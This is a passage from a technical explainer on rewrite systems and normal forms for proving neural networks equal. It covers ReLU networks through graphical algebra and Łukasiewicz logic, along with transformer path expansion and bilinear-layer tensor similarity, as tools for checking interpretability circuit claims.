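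The problems come in three versions. The simplest has only wires and crossings of two wires, the next allows whole bundles of wires to cross, and the hardest also includes boxes. The team generated 100 problems for each size range, with up to 200 compositions, and gave each prover 30 seconds per problem. The solver cvc5 proved every 5-wire problem without boxes. With boxes, it struggled once the formulas had more than about 100 compositions, even though no problem had more than 5 wires. The prover Vampire solved no problem with boxes that had more than 25 compositions.

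Most of these problems are trivial for someone looking at the drawings. The provers mostly rearrange brackets and identity wires, which the hypergraph method of Bonchi and colleagues avoids. An off-the-shelf prover may therefore struggle with the diagram of a neural network, since even a tiny network has far more than 100 compositions. *Towards Term-based Verification of Diagrammatic Equivalence* (2026) develops normal forms and verified rewriting for such formulas, and VyZX puts the ZX-calculus itself inside a proof assistant.

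### What a trained network lacks

The ZX-calculus works well for several reasons, but only one of them clearly carries over to neural networks. The calculus has very few generators, namely two families of spiders and the Hadamard gate, and a ReLU network can likewise be drawn with only six kinds of box.

ZX diagrams represent linear maps, and a linear map is determined by what it does to finitely many basis states, so anyone can verify a rewrite rule by a finite calculation. Quantum circuits are also reversible, so we can prove two circuits equal by composing one with the inverse of the other and reducing the result to bare wires. ReLU is not linear, and it has no inverse because it maps both −1 and −2 to 0. A checker for networks therefore can't use this method and has to rewrite one diagram into the other, or both into a common normal form.

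Exact angles also make ZX proofs easier. Eight T gates in a row cancel out, for example, because 8 × π/4 is exactly 2π. Engineers chose these angles, whereas trained weights have no such relations between them. A checker that gets stuck when an angle is off by 10^−15 would also get stuck on a weight that is 1.99 when it should be 2.

Another advantage of the benchmark pairs is that a compiler made one quantum circuit from the other through steps meant to preserve its meaning. If the compiler works, the two are equal and a reasonably short proof exists. In contrast, a researcher who proposes a circuit for part of a neural network usually found it through experiments, so there is no guarantee that the circuit equals that part of the network or that a short chain of rewrites connects them.

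The ZX-calculus rules for copying and adding have close counterparts in neural networks. Copying the sum of two real numbers gives the same result as copying each number and then adding the copies, which is the bialgebra law, and x + (−1)·x = 0 takes the place of the Hopf law. But nothing in the ZX-calculus corresponds to max(0, x), so the rules for ReLU have to come from somewhere else.

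## Are there complete rewrite rules for ReLU networks?

Yes, there are at least two complete sets. One belongs to a string-diagram calculus from 2021 that covers all piecewise-linear relations, including ReLU. The other, from 2026, applies the axioms of a many-valued logic to formulas translated from a ReLU network. If two networks compute the same function on the relevant inputs, rewriting with either set can prove it, but there is still no practical way to find the proof.

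### The linear part

Without ρ, a layer only copies numbers, scales them and adds them. Filippo Bonchi, Paweł Sobociński and Fabio Zanasi found complete rules for diagrams of this kind, in a system with the name graphical linear algebra. The version for matrices has five kinds of box: copy, discard, add, the constant 0, and multiplication by r for each number r. Apart from some bookkeeping for discard, 0 and 1, the rules are these:

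- The order and grouping of copies and additions do not matter.
- Copying and adding obey the bialgebra law from Section 2.
- A scaling box slides through copy boxes and addition boxes.
- ×r followed by ×s is ×(rs).
- If a wire splits, passes through ×r on one branch and ×s on the other, and the branches then add up, the result is ×(r + s).

These rules are enough to multiply matrices. Suppose one layer computes u₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ and u₂ = x₂, and the next computes v₁ = u₁ and v₂ = 3u₁ + u₂. Joining their diagrams gives a larger diagram from x₁ and x₂ to v₁ and v₂, which simplifies as follows.

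1. An addition box produces u₁, and a copy box then splits it. By the bialgebra law, copy x₁ and 2x₂ first and add the copies in pairs. One sum is v₁. The other goes on to the ×3 box.
2. Slide the ×3 box back through the addition box before it, so that x₁ and 2x₂ each pass through their own ×3.
3. Slide the ×2 box through the copy box that follows it. On the way to v₂, ×2 and ×3 now stand next to each other and merge into ×6.
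4. x₂ now reaches v₂ along two routes, one with ×6 and one, through u₂, with no box on it. Merge them into a single route with ×7.

Each input now reaches each output along exactly one route. The routes to v₁ carry 1 and 2, and the routes to v₂ carry 3 and 7. These are the rows of the matrix product [1 0; 3 1]·[1 2; 0 1] = [1 2; 3 7]. Every diagram made from these boxes reduces to this shape, so the linear part of a network has a normal form. One can therefore compare two diagrams by comparing their matrices.

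### ReLU as a relation

*Graphical Piecewise-Linear Algebra* (Boisseau and Piedeleu, 2021) extends this system to include ReLU. Its diagrams stand for relations instead of functions. A diagram with n wires on the left and m on the right stands for a set of pairs (x, y), where x lists the left values and y the right ones. Composing two diagrams gives the set of pairs (x, z) for which some y puts (x, y) in the first diagram's set and (y, z) in the second's.

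Wires can safely bend backwards in this calculus of relations, unlike in the diagrams of functions in Section 1, because some boxes cannot slide through a copy box. For example, the box for x ≥ y relates x to every number up to x. Choosing one such number and copying it always gives two equal numbers, but choosing twice can give different ones.

The basic boxes are copy, discard, add and zero with their mirror images, scaling, the constant 1, and the ≥ box. Diagrams built from these boxes can represent any polyhedron, meaning the set of solutions to finitely many linear inequalities. The graph of ReLU bends at 0, so it is not a polyhedron, but it is the union of two polyhedra, the half-line where x ≤ 0 and y = 0 and the half-line where x ≥ 0 and y = x. Boisseau and Piedeleu therefore allow finite unions of diagrams, which can represent all piecewise-linear relations.

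A complete set of rules for polyhedra already existed. Extending it to unions of polyhedra required only one more axiom, totality, which states that every number is at least 0 or at most 0. Section 1 proved ρ(x) − ρ(−x) = x by treating x ≥ 0 and x < 0 separately, and the proof in this calculus has nearly the same form. Totality splits the diagram into two cases, and the rules for polyhedra complete the proof in each case.

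The completeness proof does this on a larger scale. It takes two diagrams with the same meaning, collects every flat boundary that occurs in either, and uses totality to cut both diagrams along all of these boundaries. Each diagram becomes a union of pieces with the same possible edges. The proof then takes a piece d of the first diagram and a point inside it, away from every boundary that d can avoid. Some piece c of the second diagram contains that point, and because c and d have the same possible edges, c must contain all of d, which the older rules can prove. Repeating the argument for every piece, in both directions, proves the two diagrams equal.

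One can also start from less. Boisseau and Piedeleu show that graphical linear algebra with the constant 1 needs only one more box, and that ReLU, maximum or absolute value will do equally well, since each gives the others:

- max(x, y) = x + ρ(y − x)
- |x| = max(x, −x)
- ρ(x) = (x + |x|)/2

ReLU can replace both inequalities and unions. If the input of a ρ box is left free, its possible outputs are exactly the non-negative numbers, which gives the condition y ≥ 0. If t is a free number, the possible pairs (ρ(t), ρ(−t)) form an L along the two positive axes. This L is a union of two half-lines, and Boisseau and Piedeleu build every other union from it.

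They note that their language can represent every network with ReLU activations, but leave neural networks to future work. Their example is electronics, where a diode has an L-shaped graph of this kind. They concede that proving two non-trivial circuits equal is impractical, because the number of alternatives grows exponentially with the number of diodes. Neurons cause the same problem, since a layer of 100 ReLU neurons has up to 2^100 (about 10^30) combinations of on and off, although many may be impossible.

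### Networks as formulas

*Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026) keeps much closer to the structure of a network. It follows Claude Shannon's 1938 work on switching circuits, which matched each circuit with a formula of Boolean logic, so that two circuits compute the same function exactly when the Boolean axioms turn one formula into the other. The paper does the same for ReLU networks, using Łukasiewicz logic instead of Boolean logic.

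In Łukasiewicz logic a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. It has three operations. (In Section 1, ⊕ stood for exclusive or. Here it means something else.)

- x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y), a form of "or"
- x ⊙ y = max(0, x + y − 1), a form of "and"
- ¬x = 1 − x, "not"

For example, 0.7 ⊕ 0.6 = 1 and 0.7 ⊙ 0.6 = 0.3. When x and y are 0 or 1, ⊕ is Boolean OR and ⊙ is Boolean AND. Each is a tiny ReLU network, since x ⊙ y = ρ(x + y − 1) and x ⊕ y = 1 − ρ(1 − x − y). The useful combination x ⊙ ¬y equals ρ(x − y).

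Robert McNaughton proved in 1951 that such formulas express exactly the continuous functions from [0,1]ⁿ to [0,1] that consist of linear pieces with integer coefficients. For instance, the formula x ⊙ x gives max(0, 2x − 1), but no formula gives x/2. ReLU networks with integer weights and biases, and with outputs between 0 and 1, compute exactly the same functions.

The rewrite rules are the axioms of MV algebras, the algebraic form of this logic ("MV" is short for many-valued):

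| | Rule for ⊕ | Rule for ⊙ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order | x ⊕ y = y ⊕ x | x ⊙ y = y ⊙ x |
| Grouping | x ⊕ (y ⊕ z) = (x ⊕ y) ⊕ z | x ⊙ (y ⊙ z) = (x ⊙ y) ⊙ z |
| Opposites | x ⊕ ¬x = 1 | x ⊙ ¬x = 0 |
| Absorption | x ⊕ 1 = 1 | x ⊙ 0 = 0 |
| Neutral element | x ⊕ 0 = x | x ⊙ 1 = x |
| Negation | ¬(x ⊕ y) = ¬x ⊙ ¬y | ¬(x ⊙ y) = ¬x ⊕ ¬y |
| Maximum, minimum | (x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ y = (y ⊙ ¬x) ⊕ x | (x ⊕ ¬y) ⊙ y = (y ⊕ ¬x) ⊙ x |

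Two more equations express ¬¬x = x and ¬0 = 1. In the last row, both sides of the first equation equal max(x, y), and both sides of the second equal min(x, y). The Boolean law x ⊕ x = x cannot be included because 0.3 ⊕ 0.3 = 0.6.

C. C. Chang proved in the late 1950s that these axioms are complete, meaning that if two formulas have the same value for all inputs in [0,1], finitely many applications of the axioms turn one into the other. The proof is much harder than in the Boolean case, where one can list all 2ⁿ combinations of inputs, because inputs that vary continuously can't be listed.

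### From a network to formulas and back

To use Chang's theorem, Zhang and Bölcskei need ways to turn networks into formulas, rewrite the formulas without losing track of the layers, and turn the results back into networks.

Extraction first replaces ReLU, written ρ, with its clipped version, σ(t) = min(1, max(0, t)), so that every value inside the network stays between 0 and 1. This changes nothing for a neuron whose input never exceeds 1. If the input can exceed 1 but not 2, two clipped neurons replace the original, because ρ(t) = σ(t) + σ(t − 1) for t ≤ 2. Larger ranges require more clipped neurons.

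Then turn each clipped neuron into a formula by removing its inputs one unit of weight at a time, with the identity

σ(f) = (σ(f − x) ⊕ x) ⊙ σ(f − x + 1).

For the neuron σ(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1), removing x₁ gives

(σ(−x₂ + x₃ − 1) ⊕ x₁) ⊙ σ(−x₂ + x₃).

The argument of the first σ is never positive, so that σ is 0. The second σ is ρ(x₃ − x₂), which equals x₃ ⊙ ¬x₂. The neuron's formula is therefore x₁ ⊙ (x₃ ⊙ ¬x₂). A negative weight requires one more identity, σ(f) = ¬σ(1 − f), which flips the weight's sign.

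Zhang and Bölcskei keep the network's layers and write each neuron's formula on its node, calling the result a substitution graph. Substituting each layer's formulas into the next would give one long formula for the whole network, but it would lose information. For example, the networks ρ(ρ(4x − 3) + ρ(2x − 1) − 1) and ρ(3ρ(2x − 1) − 2) both compute max(0, 6x − 5) on [0,1] but have different numbers of neurons. Their long formulas both consist of six copies of x joined by ⊙, with different brackets.

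**Derivation.** Three moves act on substitution graphs:

- A node rewrite applies an axiom to the formula on one node.
- A layer collapse substitutes the formulas of one layer into the next and removes the emptied layer.
- A layer expansion does the reverse, moving parts of formulas out into a new layer.

These moves are enough to turn any graph into any other graph that computes the same function. The first step is to collapse the first graph into a single node that holds one long formula. By Chang's theorem, this formula can be rewritten into the one that the second graph collapses to, which can then be expanded into the second graph's layers.

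If each node's formula is one that extraction produces from a single clipped neuron, one can read off the weights and biases and rebuild a network. The identity σ(t) = ρ(t) − ρ(t − 1) turns the clipped neurons back into ReLU neurons, and duplicates merge or cancel.

### What the theorem covers

The main theorem is that two non-degenerate ReLU networks that map [0,1]ⁿ into [0,1] compute the same function on [0,1]ⁿ if and only if the axioms can turn the graph of one into the graph of the other. A network is non-degenerate if every hidden neuron is positive on some input and zero on another, no two neurons in a layer compute the same function of the previous layer, and every hidden neuron has at least one non-zero outgoing weight.

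Which axioms one needs depends on the weights:

| Weights and biases | New operations | New axioms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integer | none | none |
| Rational | δₙx = x/n, for n = 1, 2, 3, … | n copies of δₙx joined by ⊕ give x; δₙx ⊙ (n − 1 copies of δₙx joined by ⊕) = 0 |
| Real | Δᵣx = rx, for r between 0 and 1 | Δᵣ(x ⊙ ¬y) = Δᵣx ⊙ ¬Δᵣy; the same law with the roles of number and variable exchanged; Δᵣ(Δₛx) = Δᵣₛx; Δ₁x = x |

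Rational weights cover every network stored on a computer, though the proofs use exact arithmetic. With real weights, the theorem extends to any bounded box of inputs and any range of outputs, because the first and last layers can be adjusted to rescale the box to [0,1]ⁿ and the output to lie in [0,1]. Another version covers networks with integer weights on a finite grid of evenly spaced inputs, such as b-bit fixed-point numbers. It needs extra axioms because more pairs of networks agree on a grid than on the whole box.

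The non-degeneracy conditions ensure that extraction followed by construction returns exactly the original network. Chang's theorem holds without them.

If a component and a circuit are both ReLU networks and are equal on a region, there is always a proof by rewriting of the "equal on a region" claim from the table in Section 1. A component with several outputs needs one proof per output. The theorem does not cover attention heads, which multiply values by each other, or networks that match only approximately, since these are not equal.

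### Removing a dead branch

Zhang and Bölcskei give an example that resembles a small circuit claim. The network has inputs x and y and three neurons in its first layer:

- ρ(x + y − 1), which is x ⊙ y
- ρ(y − x), which is ¬x ⊙ y
- ρ(x − y), which is x ⊙ ¬y

A further neuron joins the last two with ⊙, and the output combines its result with x ⊙ y. The claim is that the first neuron alone does all the work. The formula for the whole network is

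(x ⊙ y) ⊕ ((¬x ⊙ y) ⊙ (x ⊙ ¬y)),

and the proof runs as follows.

1. By the order and grouping rules for ⊙, rearrange the second half: (x ⊙ y) ⊕ ((x ⊙ ¬x) ⊙ (y ⊙ ¬y)).
2. By the rule of opposites, x ⊙ ¬x and y ⊙ ¬y are both 0: (x ⊙ y) ⊕ (0 ⊙ 0).
3. By absorption, 0 ⊙ 0 = 0: (x ⊙ y) ⊕ 0.
4. Since 0 is neutral for ⊕, what remains is x ⊙ y.

The four neurons and the output node therefore reduce to ρ(x + y − 1). At x = 0.9 and y = 0.4, the first layer gives 0.3, 0 and 0.5. The joining neuron computes ρ(0 + 0.5 − 1) = 0, and the output is 0.3. The derivation proves that this neuron is silent for every x and y in [0,1]. (On a plain reading of the conditions, a neuron that is always silent makes the starting network degenerate. The derivation is valid all the same, because the axioms are sound.)

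### Why changes within one layer are not enough

A symmetry of a network is a change to its weights or layout that leaves its function alone. The familiar ones act within a single layer. One can reorder the neurons, or multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by λ > 0 and divide its outgoing weights by λ, since ρ(λx)/λ = ρ(x). One can also replace a neuron by several, as in

ρ(2x) = ρ(2x − 1) − ρ(1 − 2x) + ρ(−2x) + 1,

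which follows from two uses of the two-neuron rule of Section 1, once with 2x and once with 2x − 1 on the wire. For networks that use the smooth function tanh instead of ReLU, Vlačić and Bölcskei proved in 2021 that single-layer symmetries are the only ones.

ReLU networks have others. The equation

ρ(1 − ρ(1 − x)) = ρ(x) − ρ(x − 1)

holds for every real x, because both sides clip x to the range from 0 to 1. At x = 1.5, the left side is ρ(1 − 0) = 1 and the right side is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. But the left side has two hidden layers, one inside the other, and the right side has one hidden layer with two neurons. Single-layer changes never alter the number of layers, so no sequence of them leads from one side to the other.

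This settles the question for inputs on the whole real line. Zhang and Bölcskei note that the example is weaker on [0,1], where 1 − x is never negative, so the inner ρ leaves it unchanged and both sides equal x. Zhang and Bölcskei call such cases pseudo-deep.

In a truly deep symmetry, an inner ReLU has to switch between on and off within the box. The maximum axiom is their main example. In ordinary arithmetic it says

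ρ(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ = ρ(x₁ − x₂) + x₂.

At x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0.8, the left side is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 with the ReLU on, and the right side is 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 with the ReLU off. Zhang and Bölcskei count this as deep because ⊕ adds a second ReLU around the first, which makes the left side 1 − ρ(1 − x₁ − ρ(x₂ − x₁)). But the outer ReLU never switches off, because its input is 1 − max(x₁, x₂), which cannot be negative when x₁ and x₂ are in [0,1]. The rule therefore reduces to the two-neuron rule with x₂ − x₁ as its input.

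The grouping rule for ⊙ is a clearer case:

ρ(x + ρ(y + z − 1) − 1) = ρ(ρ(x + y − 1) + z − 1).

Here both the inner and the outer ReLUs switch within the box. With x = 0.9, y = 0.8 and z = 0.7, both sides are 0.4. The equation can fail outside the box. At x = 2 and y = z = 0, for example, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. A rewrite tool for networks would therefore have to track the range of values on every wire, which the ZX-calculus never requires.

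Other work studies network symmetries one depth at a time, as in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) and *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026).

### A proof that passes through something that is not a network

The maximum axiom also shows why layers sometimes have to collapse. On [0,1], the networks ρ(x₁ − x₂) + ρ(x₂) and ρ(x₂ − x₁) + ρ(x₁) both compute max(x₁, x₂). Their formulas are x₂ ⊕ (x₁ ⊙ ¬x₂) and x₁ ⊕ ¬(¬x₂ ⊕ x₁), and the derivation is

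x₂ ⊕ (x₁ ⊙ ¬x₂)
= (x₁ ⊙ ¬x₂) ⊕ x₂ (order)
= (x₂ ⊙ ¬x₁) ⊕ x₁ (maximum)
= (¬¬x₂ ⊙ ¬x₁) ⊕ x₁ (double negation)
= ¬(¬x₂ ⊕ x₁) ⊕ x₁ (negation)
= x₁ ⊕ ¬(¬x₂ ⊕ x₁) (order).

The first step involves only the output node. In the second step, the axiom changes a formula that is split between a hidden neuron, which carries x₁ ⊙ ¬x₂, and the output node, which carries the ⊕, so one has to collapse the hidden layer first. The one remaining node then computes max(x₁, x₂). No single neuron can do this, because a neuron's output can slope in only one direction, while the maximum slopes along x₁ in one half of the square and along x₂ in the other. The graph is therefore not a network again until the last move expands it into two layers, which gives the second network.

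Zhang and Bölcskei see this as a difference from string-diagram calculi such as graphical linear algebra, where every intermediate diagram is legitimate. The contrast with quantum computing seems smaller, because most intermediate diagrams in a ZX simplification are not quantum circuits either. In both systems the intermediate steps have an exact meaning, which is enough for a proof.

### Finding the derivation

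The main difference from the ZX-calculus is how one finds a proof. PyZX has a small set of rewrites that always shrink the diagram, and they always succeed for Clifford circuits. No such strategy is known for Łukasiewicz formulas. Zhang and Bölcskei list it as an open problem to design an algorithm that takes two equal networks and returns the sequence of axioms that connects them.

The problem is solved for Boolean formulas. A set of rules reduces every formula to its full disjunctive normal form, which lists all the input combinations that make the formula true. The reduction always terminates, and applying the rules in a different order gives the same result. Two equal formulas can therefore be connected by reducing both and reversing the second reduction. Łukasiewicz formulas also have normal forms, but mathematicians compute them from the linear pieces of the function the formula represents,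 which doesn't produce a chain of axiom applications.

One could list every formula within one step of the first, then every formula within two steps, and continue until the second formula appears. By Chang's theorem, it must eventually appear. The theorem gives no useful bound on how long this takes, and Zhang and Bölcskei give none for the length of a derivation. Deciding whether two ReLU networks compute the same function is computationally hard in general, so it is unlikely that every case has a short derivation.

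The formulas can also be very long. An earlier paper, *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2024), showed that a clipped neuron with integer weights yields a formula with at most 2^m − 1 occurrences of variables, where m is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. For m = 30, this limit is about a billion. Much of this length comes from repeated subformulas. If all the weights are positive, for instance, removing k units of weight leaves at most k + 1 different subformulas, so a program that stores each one once would need far less space.

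Collapsing layers adds to the growth, because each neuron's formula is copied into every neuron that uses it. In a network with 100 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the inputs appear a million times in the fully collapsed formula, even if each neuron's formula contains each of its variables only once. The general proof that the three moves suffice uses this fully collapsed formula. A practical method would have to collapse only the few layers that a given step needs, as in the example with the maximum.

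The existing software covers only extraction. Zhang and Bölcskei's Python program, published with the 2024 paper, extracts formulas from ReLU networks with integer, rational or real weights. The 2026 paper adds the theory of derivation but no program that finds derivations, and its examples are small networks they built by hand. Nobody appears to have used either Boisseau and Piedeleu's diagrams or the logic to prove a trained component equal to a circuit that a researcher proposed for it.

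The closest experiments on trained networks avoid the problem by changing the training. In *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, Leandro (2026) trained small networks of clipped neurons on six standard datasets while pushing every weight towards −1, 0 or 1. A neuron with p weights of +1 and n weights of −1 computes the "and" of its inputs if its bias is 1 − p, and the "or" if its bias is n, with each input whose weight is −1 negated first. One can then read a formula directly off the trained network.

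On MONK-3, an artificial task about robots with features such as body shape and jacket colour, one network was converted into the formula ¬(body_shape ⊕ jacket_colour), which classified 97.2% of cases correctly. One of Leandro's three training methods reached whole-number weights in every run on all six datasets, but whole-number weights do not guarantee a readable neuron. If a neuron's weights and bias fit neither pattern, the method splits it into smaller neurons and, if no split is exact, uses the closest formula it finds, measured on a finite grid of inputs. The result is then an approximation without a proof. Even an exact formula describes a network that training had forced to take a logical form, whereas interpretability researchers usually have to explain a network that someone else has already trained.

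## What can be proved about transformers and about networks built from multiplication?

The rules for ReLU networks do not cover attention heads, which multiply values by each other. Ordinary algebra handles multiplication well, and researchers can use it to rewrite the attention layers of a standard transformer exactly, as long as they hold fixed how much each position in the text draws on each other position. A network whose only nonlinear step is multiplication computes a polynomial, and two polynomials are equal exactly when their coefficients match. This makes such networks much easier to prove things about, but few people train them.

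### Tensor networks

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices; a vector has one and a matrix has two. In 1971 the physicist Roger Penrose introduced a notation that draws a tensor as a shape with one wire per index. Joining two wires means multiplying the entries whose indices match and summing over that index, so joining vectors a and b gives Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ. Taylor (2024) drew all of GPT-2 this way in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, and *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) applies the notation to models designed to be readable.

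A tensor network is a string diagram, but its wires have a different meaning from those in the diagrams for ReLU networks. In a ReLU diagram, ten parallel wires carry ten numbers. In a tensor network, as in the ZX-calculus, ten parallel wires with two index values each represent a table of 2^10 = 1,024 numbers, one for each combination of index values.

The sums in a tensor network can be done in any order without changing the result. In W₂W₁x, for example, one can multiply the two matrices before knowing x. With an ordinary activation function ρ, as in W₂ρ(W₁x), the matrices cannot be multiplied together first, because W₁x has to be computed before ρ is applied. Taylor draws ρ as a bubble around the part of the diagram that has to be computed first.

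### Path expansion

A transformer keeps one vector for each position in the text. The vector starts as a matrix W_E times the token (the word or piece of a word) at that position. Each layer reads these vectors and adds its output to them, and at the end a matrix W_U turns them into scores for the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studied small transformers with only attention layers.

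Each head has an attention pattern A, a table that gives how much each position takes from each other position. It also has a matrix W_OV, which determines what the head copies and how it writes the result. The head's output is (A ⊗ W_OV)x, where A mixes positions and W_OV acts on the vector at each position. With I for the identity, a model with one layer is

T = (I ⊗ W_U)(I + Σₕ Aʰ ⊗ W_OVʰ)(I ⊗ W_E),

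and multiplying out gives

T = I ⊗ W_U W_E + Σₕ Aʰ ⊗ (W_U W_OVʰ W_E).

This requires only the distributive law and the rule (A ⊗ B)(C ⊗ D) = AC ⊗ BD, the law for four boxes in a square from Section 1. Each term is a path through the network. The first path goes directly from a token to the scores for the next token, and each of the others passes through one head.

The equation holds for every input if Aʰ is the pattern that the head produces on that input. To get a fixed linear map, Elhage and colleagues freeze the patterns by running the model once, saving its patterns, and using them in a second run.

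Some conclusions follow from the formula without testing. Suppose one head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", both by copying information from "keep". The information it copies depends only on that word, so the head must also make the incorrect phrase "keep … in bay" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in their models.

A second layer adds terms that pass through two heads, of the form A²A¹ ⊗ (W_U W_OV² W_OV¹ W_E), where 1 and 2 label the heads. With 12 heads per layer, two layers give 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 terms. Twelve such layers, as many as GPT-2 has, give 13^12, or about 2 × 10^13. The expansion is exact, but a circuit is an approximation because it keeps only a few of these terms. Taylor says that only experiments can show whether a few terms account for most of the output.

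### Where the algebra stops

The head computes its attention pattern from scores. The score for positions i and j is xᵢᵀW_QK xⱼ, which we can expand as before, even in the second layer, where each x is already a sum of paths. But the head then applies softmax, which replaces each score s with e^s and divides by the row's total, so the weights add up to 1.

The softmax of a sum is not the sum of the softmaxes. If an attention head gives two positions scores of 2 and 0, the first gets a weight of e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88. Suppose the 2 is the sum of two paths that contribute 1 each. Either path alone would give a weight of 0.73, and those weights add up to 1.46, not 0.88. Because the weight cannot be split between paths the way the score can, Taylor warns that an expansion through the attention patterns is not strictly true.

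We can still prove some equalities. Ignoring position information, two models with one attention layer are equal on all inputs if their direct paths match and, for every head, the products W_EᵀW_QK W_E and W_U W_OV W_E match. The attention scores are then equal in both models, so the proof doesn't depend on how the softmax works. The converse is false, because adding a constant to a whole row of scores leaves the softmax unchanged, so models with different score matrices can be equal.

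Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector by its own spread, causes a similar problem. Elhage and colleagues leave it out because they can merge it into the neighbouring weights up to a scaling factor, but that factor changes with the input, so the merged weights are not constants. Elhage and colleagues also leave out MLP layers, the layers of ordinary neurons that hold most of a transformer's parameters, and call this a major weakness.

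Another option is to replace all three parts before training:

| Part | Standard version | Version built from multiplication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MLP layer | D ρ(Lx) | D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx)) |
| Attention pattern | softmax of one table of scores | two tables of scores multiplied entry by entry |
| Normalisation | divide each vector by its own size | divide by an average that is constant after training |

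Here D, L and R are matrices of weights, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. (In Section 3 it was a logical "and".)

### Layers that multiply

The layer D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx)) is a bilinear layer. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, describe it completely by a tensor with three indices:

yᵢ = Σⱼₖ Bᵢⱼₖ xⱼxₖ, where Bᵢⱼₖ = Σₕ Dᵢₕ Lₕⱼ Rₕₖ.

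Every output is thus a quadratic polynomial in the inputs. Putting a constant 1 in front of x adds linear and constant terms. Bilinear attention is also a polynomial, of degree 5. Each table of scores has degree 2 because it multiplies two vectors, so the product of two tables has degree 4, and multiplying by the copied vector raises the degree to 5.

Different weights can give the same polynomial. Take two layers with inputs x and y. One has a single hidden unit and computes (x + y)(x − y). The other has two and computes x·x − y·y. Their tensors are

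[1 −1; 1 −1] and [1 0; 0 −1].

The two tensors can be compared by their cosine, which is the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the product of their lengths. Here the cosine is 2/(2 × √2) = 0.71, although the functions are equal. The first tensor has entries of −1 for xy and +1 for yx, which cancel when the layer runs but still count in the cosine.

Symmetrisation removes them by replacing each entry Bⱼₖ with the average of Bⱼₖ and Bₖⱼ. The first tensor becomes [1 0; 0 −1], the same as the second, so the cosine is 1.

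This works for every bilinear layer. The coefficient of xⱼxₖ in the polynomial is Bⱼₖ + Bₖⱼ, which is twice the symmetrised entry, and the coefficient of xⱼ² is Bⱼⱼ, so the symmetrised tensor and the coefficients determine each other. A polynomial function has only one list of coefficients, so two layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetrised tensors are equal. For polynomials of degree n, one averages over all n! orders of the indices, and the resulting correspondence is called polarisation.

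A single bilinear layer with d inputs and K outputs has a normal form of only K(d + 1)² numbers. Stored weights are fractions, so a program can compute the normal forms of the layer and the circuit in exact arithmetic, and a match proves that they compute the same function. The same check works if the circuit claim covers only a region of inputs, because polynomials that agree on even a small box agree everywhere. ReLU networks have neither a normal form this small nor the guarantee that agreement on a box extends to all inputs.

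### Tensor similarity

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, turned this comparison into a score for whole networks, which they call tensor similarity. For networks with tensors A and B it is

sim(A, B) = ⟨A|M|B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖),

a cosine in which M determines which differences count. The lengths ‖A‖ and ‖B‖ use the same M. If M symmetrises, the score is 1 exactly when one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which two vectors have a cosine of 1 only if they point in the same direction.

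Their preferred M, the Gaussian metric, connects the score to behaviour. Suppose every input number comes independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average product of the two networks' outputs then has a formula in the weights, so nobody has to draw any samples. For two quadratic functions with symmetrised matrices S and T, the average is

2 Σⱼₖ SⱼₖTⱼₖ + (Σⱼ Sⱼⱼ)(Σⱼ Tⱼⱼ).

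For x² − y² paired with itself, this gives 2 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 4. Direct calculation gives the same answer. Since x⁴ and y⁴ each average 3 and x²y² averages 1, the average of (x² − y²)² is 3 − 2 + 3 = 4.

A stack of L bilinear layers computes a polynomial of degree up to 2^L, so its tensors become enormous as depth increases. With three layers and 256 inputs, each output has about 5 × 10^14 coefficients. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) avoids writing them out by drawing such a stack, called a χ-net, as a tree. Every unit multiplies two copies of the layer below, so a three-layer network has eight copies of the input at the bottom, and all tensors on one level of the tree are the same.

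Because of this repetition, one can compute the inner product of two networks layer by layer with a small table G, the Gram matrix. Each entry of G is the inner product between a hidden unit of network A and a hidden unit of network B. Start with the identity for G, then do the following at each layer:

1. Compute four matrix products: LL = L_A G L_Bᵀ, RR = R_A G R_Bᵀ, LR = L_A G R_Bᵀ and RL = R_A G L_Bᵀ.
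2. Combine them as E = LL ⊙ RR + LR ⊙ RL. The second term does the symmetrising.
3. The new G is D_A E D_Bᵀ.

The inner product is the sum of the diagonal of the last G. In the example, network A has L_A = [1 1], R_A = [1 −1] and D_A = 1. For network B, L_B and R_B are the identity and D_B = [1 −1]. Step 2 gives E = [1 −1] + [1 −1] = [2 −2], and step 3 gives 2 + 2 = 4. Comparing each network with itself also gives 4, so the score is 4/√(4 × 4) = 1. Without the second term in step 2, the inner product of A and B would be 2, A with itself would give 4, and B with itself would give 2, so the score would be 0.71 again.

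### What the recursion misses in deep networks

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues explain in an appendix that the recursion symmetrises each layer separately. Symmetrising across layers would destroy the tree and require the full tensor. Treating the layers separately weakens the guarantee for deep networks more than their main text suggests.

Two networks with two layers each can compute x²y² in different ways. One computes x² and y² in its first layer and multiplies them in its second. The other computes xy in its first layer and squares it in its second. In the recursion, LL ⊙ RR and LR ⊙ RL are zero at the first layer, so G is zero and the networks get a score of 0.

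For deep networks, a score of exactly 1 still proves that the functions are equal up to a positive factor, but a lower score does not prove that they differ. The published recursion leaves out the second term of the Gaussian formula. The team's blog post of the same title, *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, calls the computation "a very tight approximation", which may be fair for the networks they trained but is not true in general.

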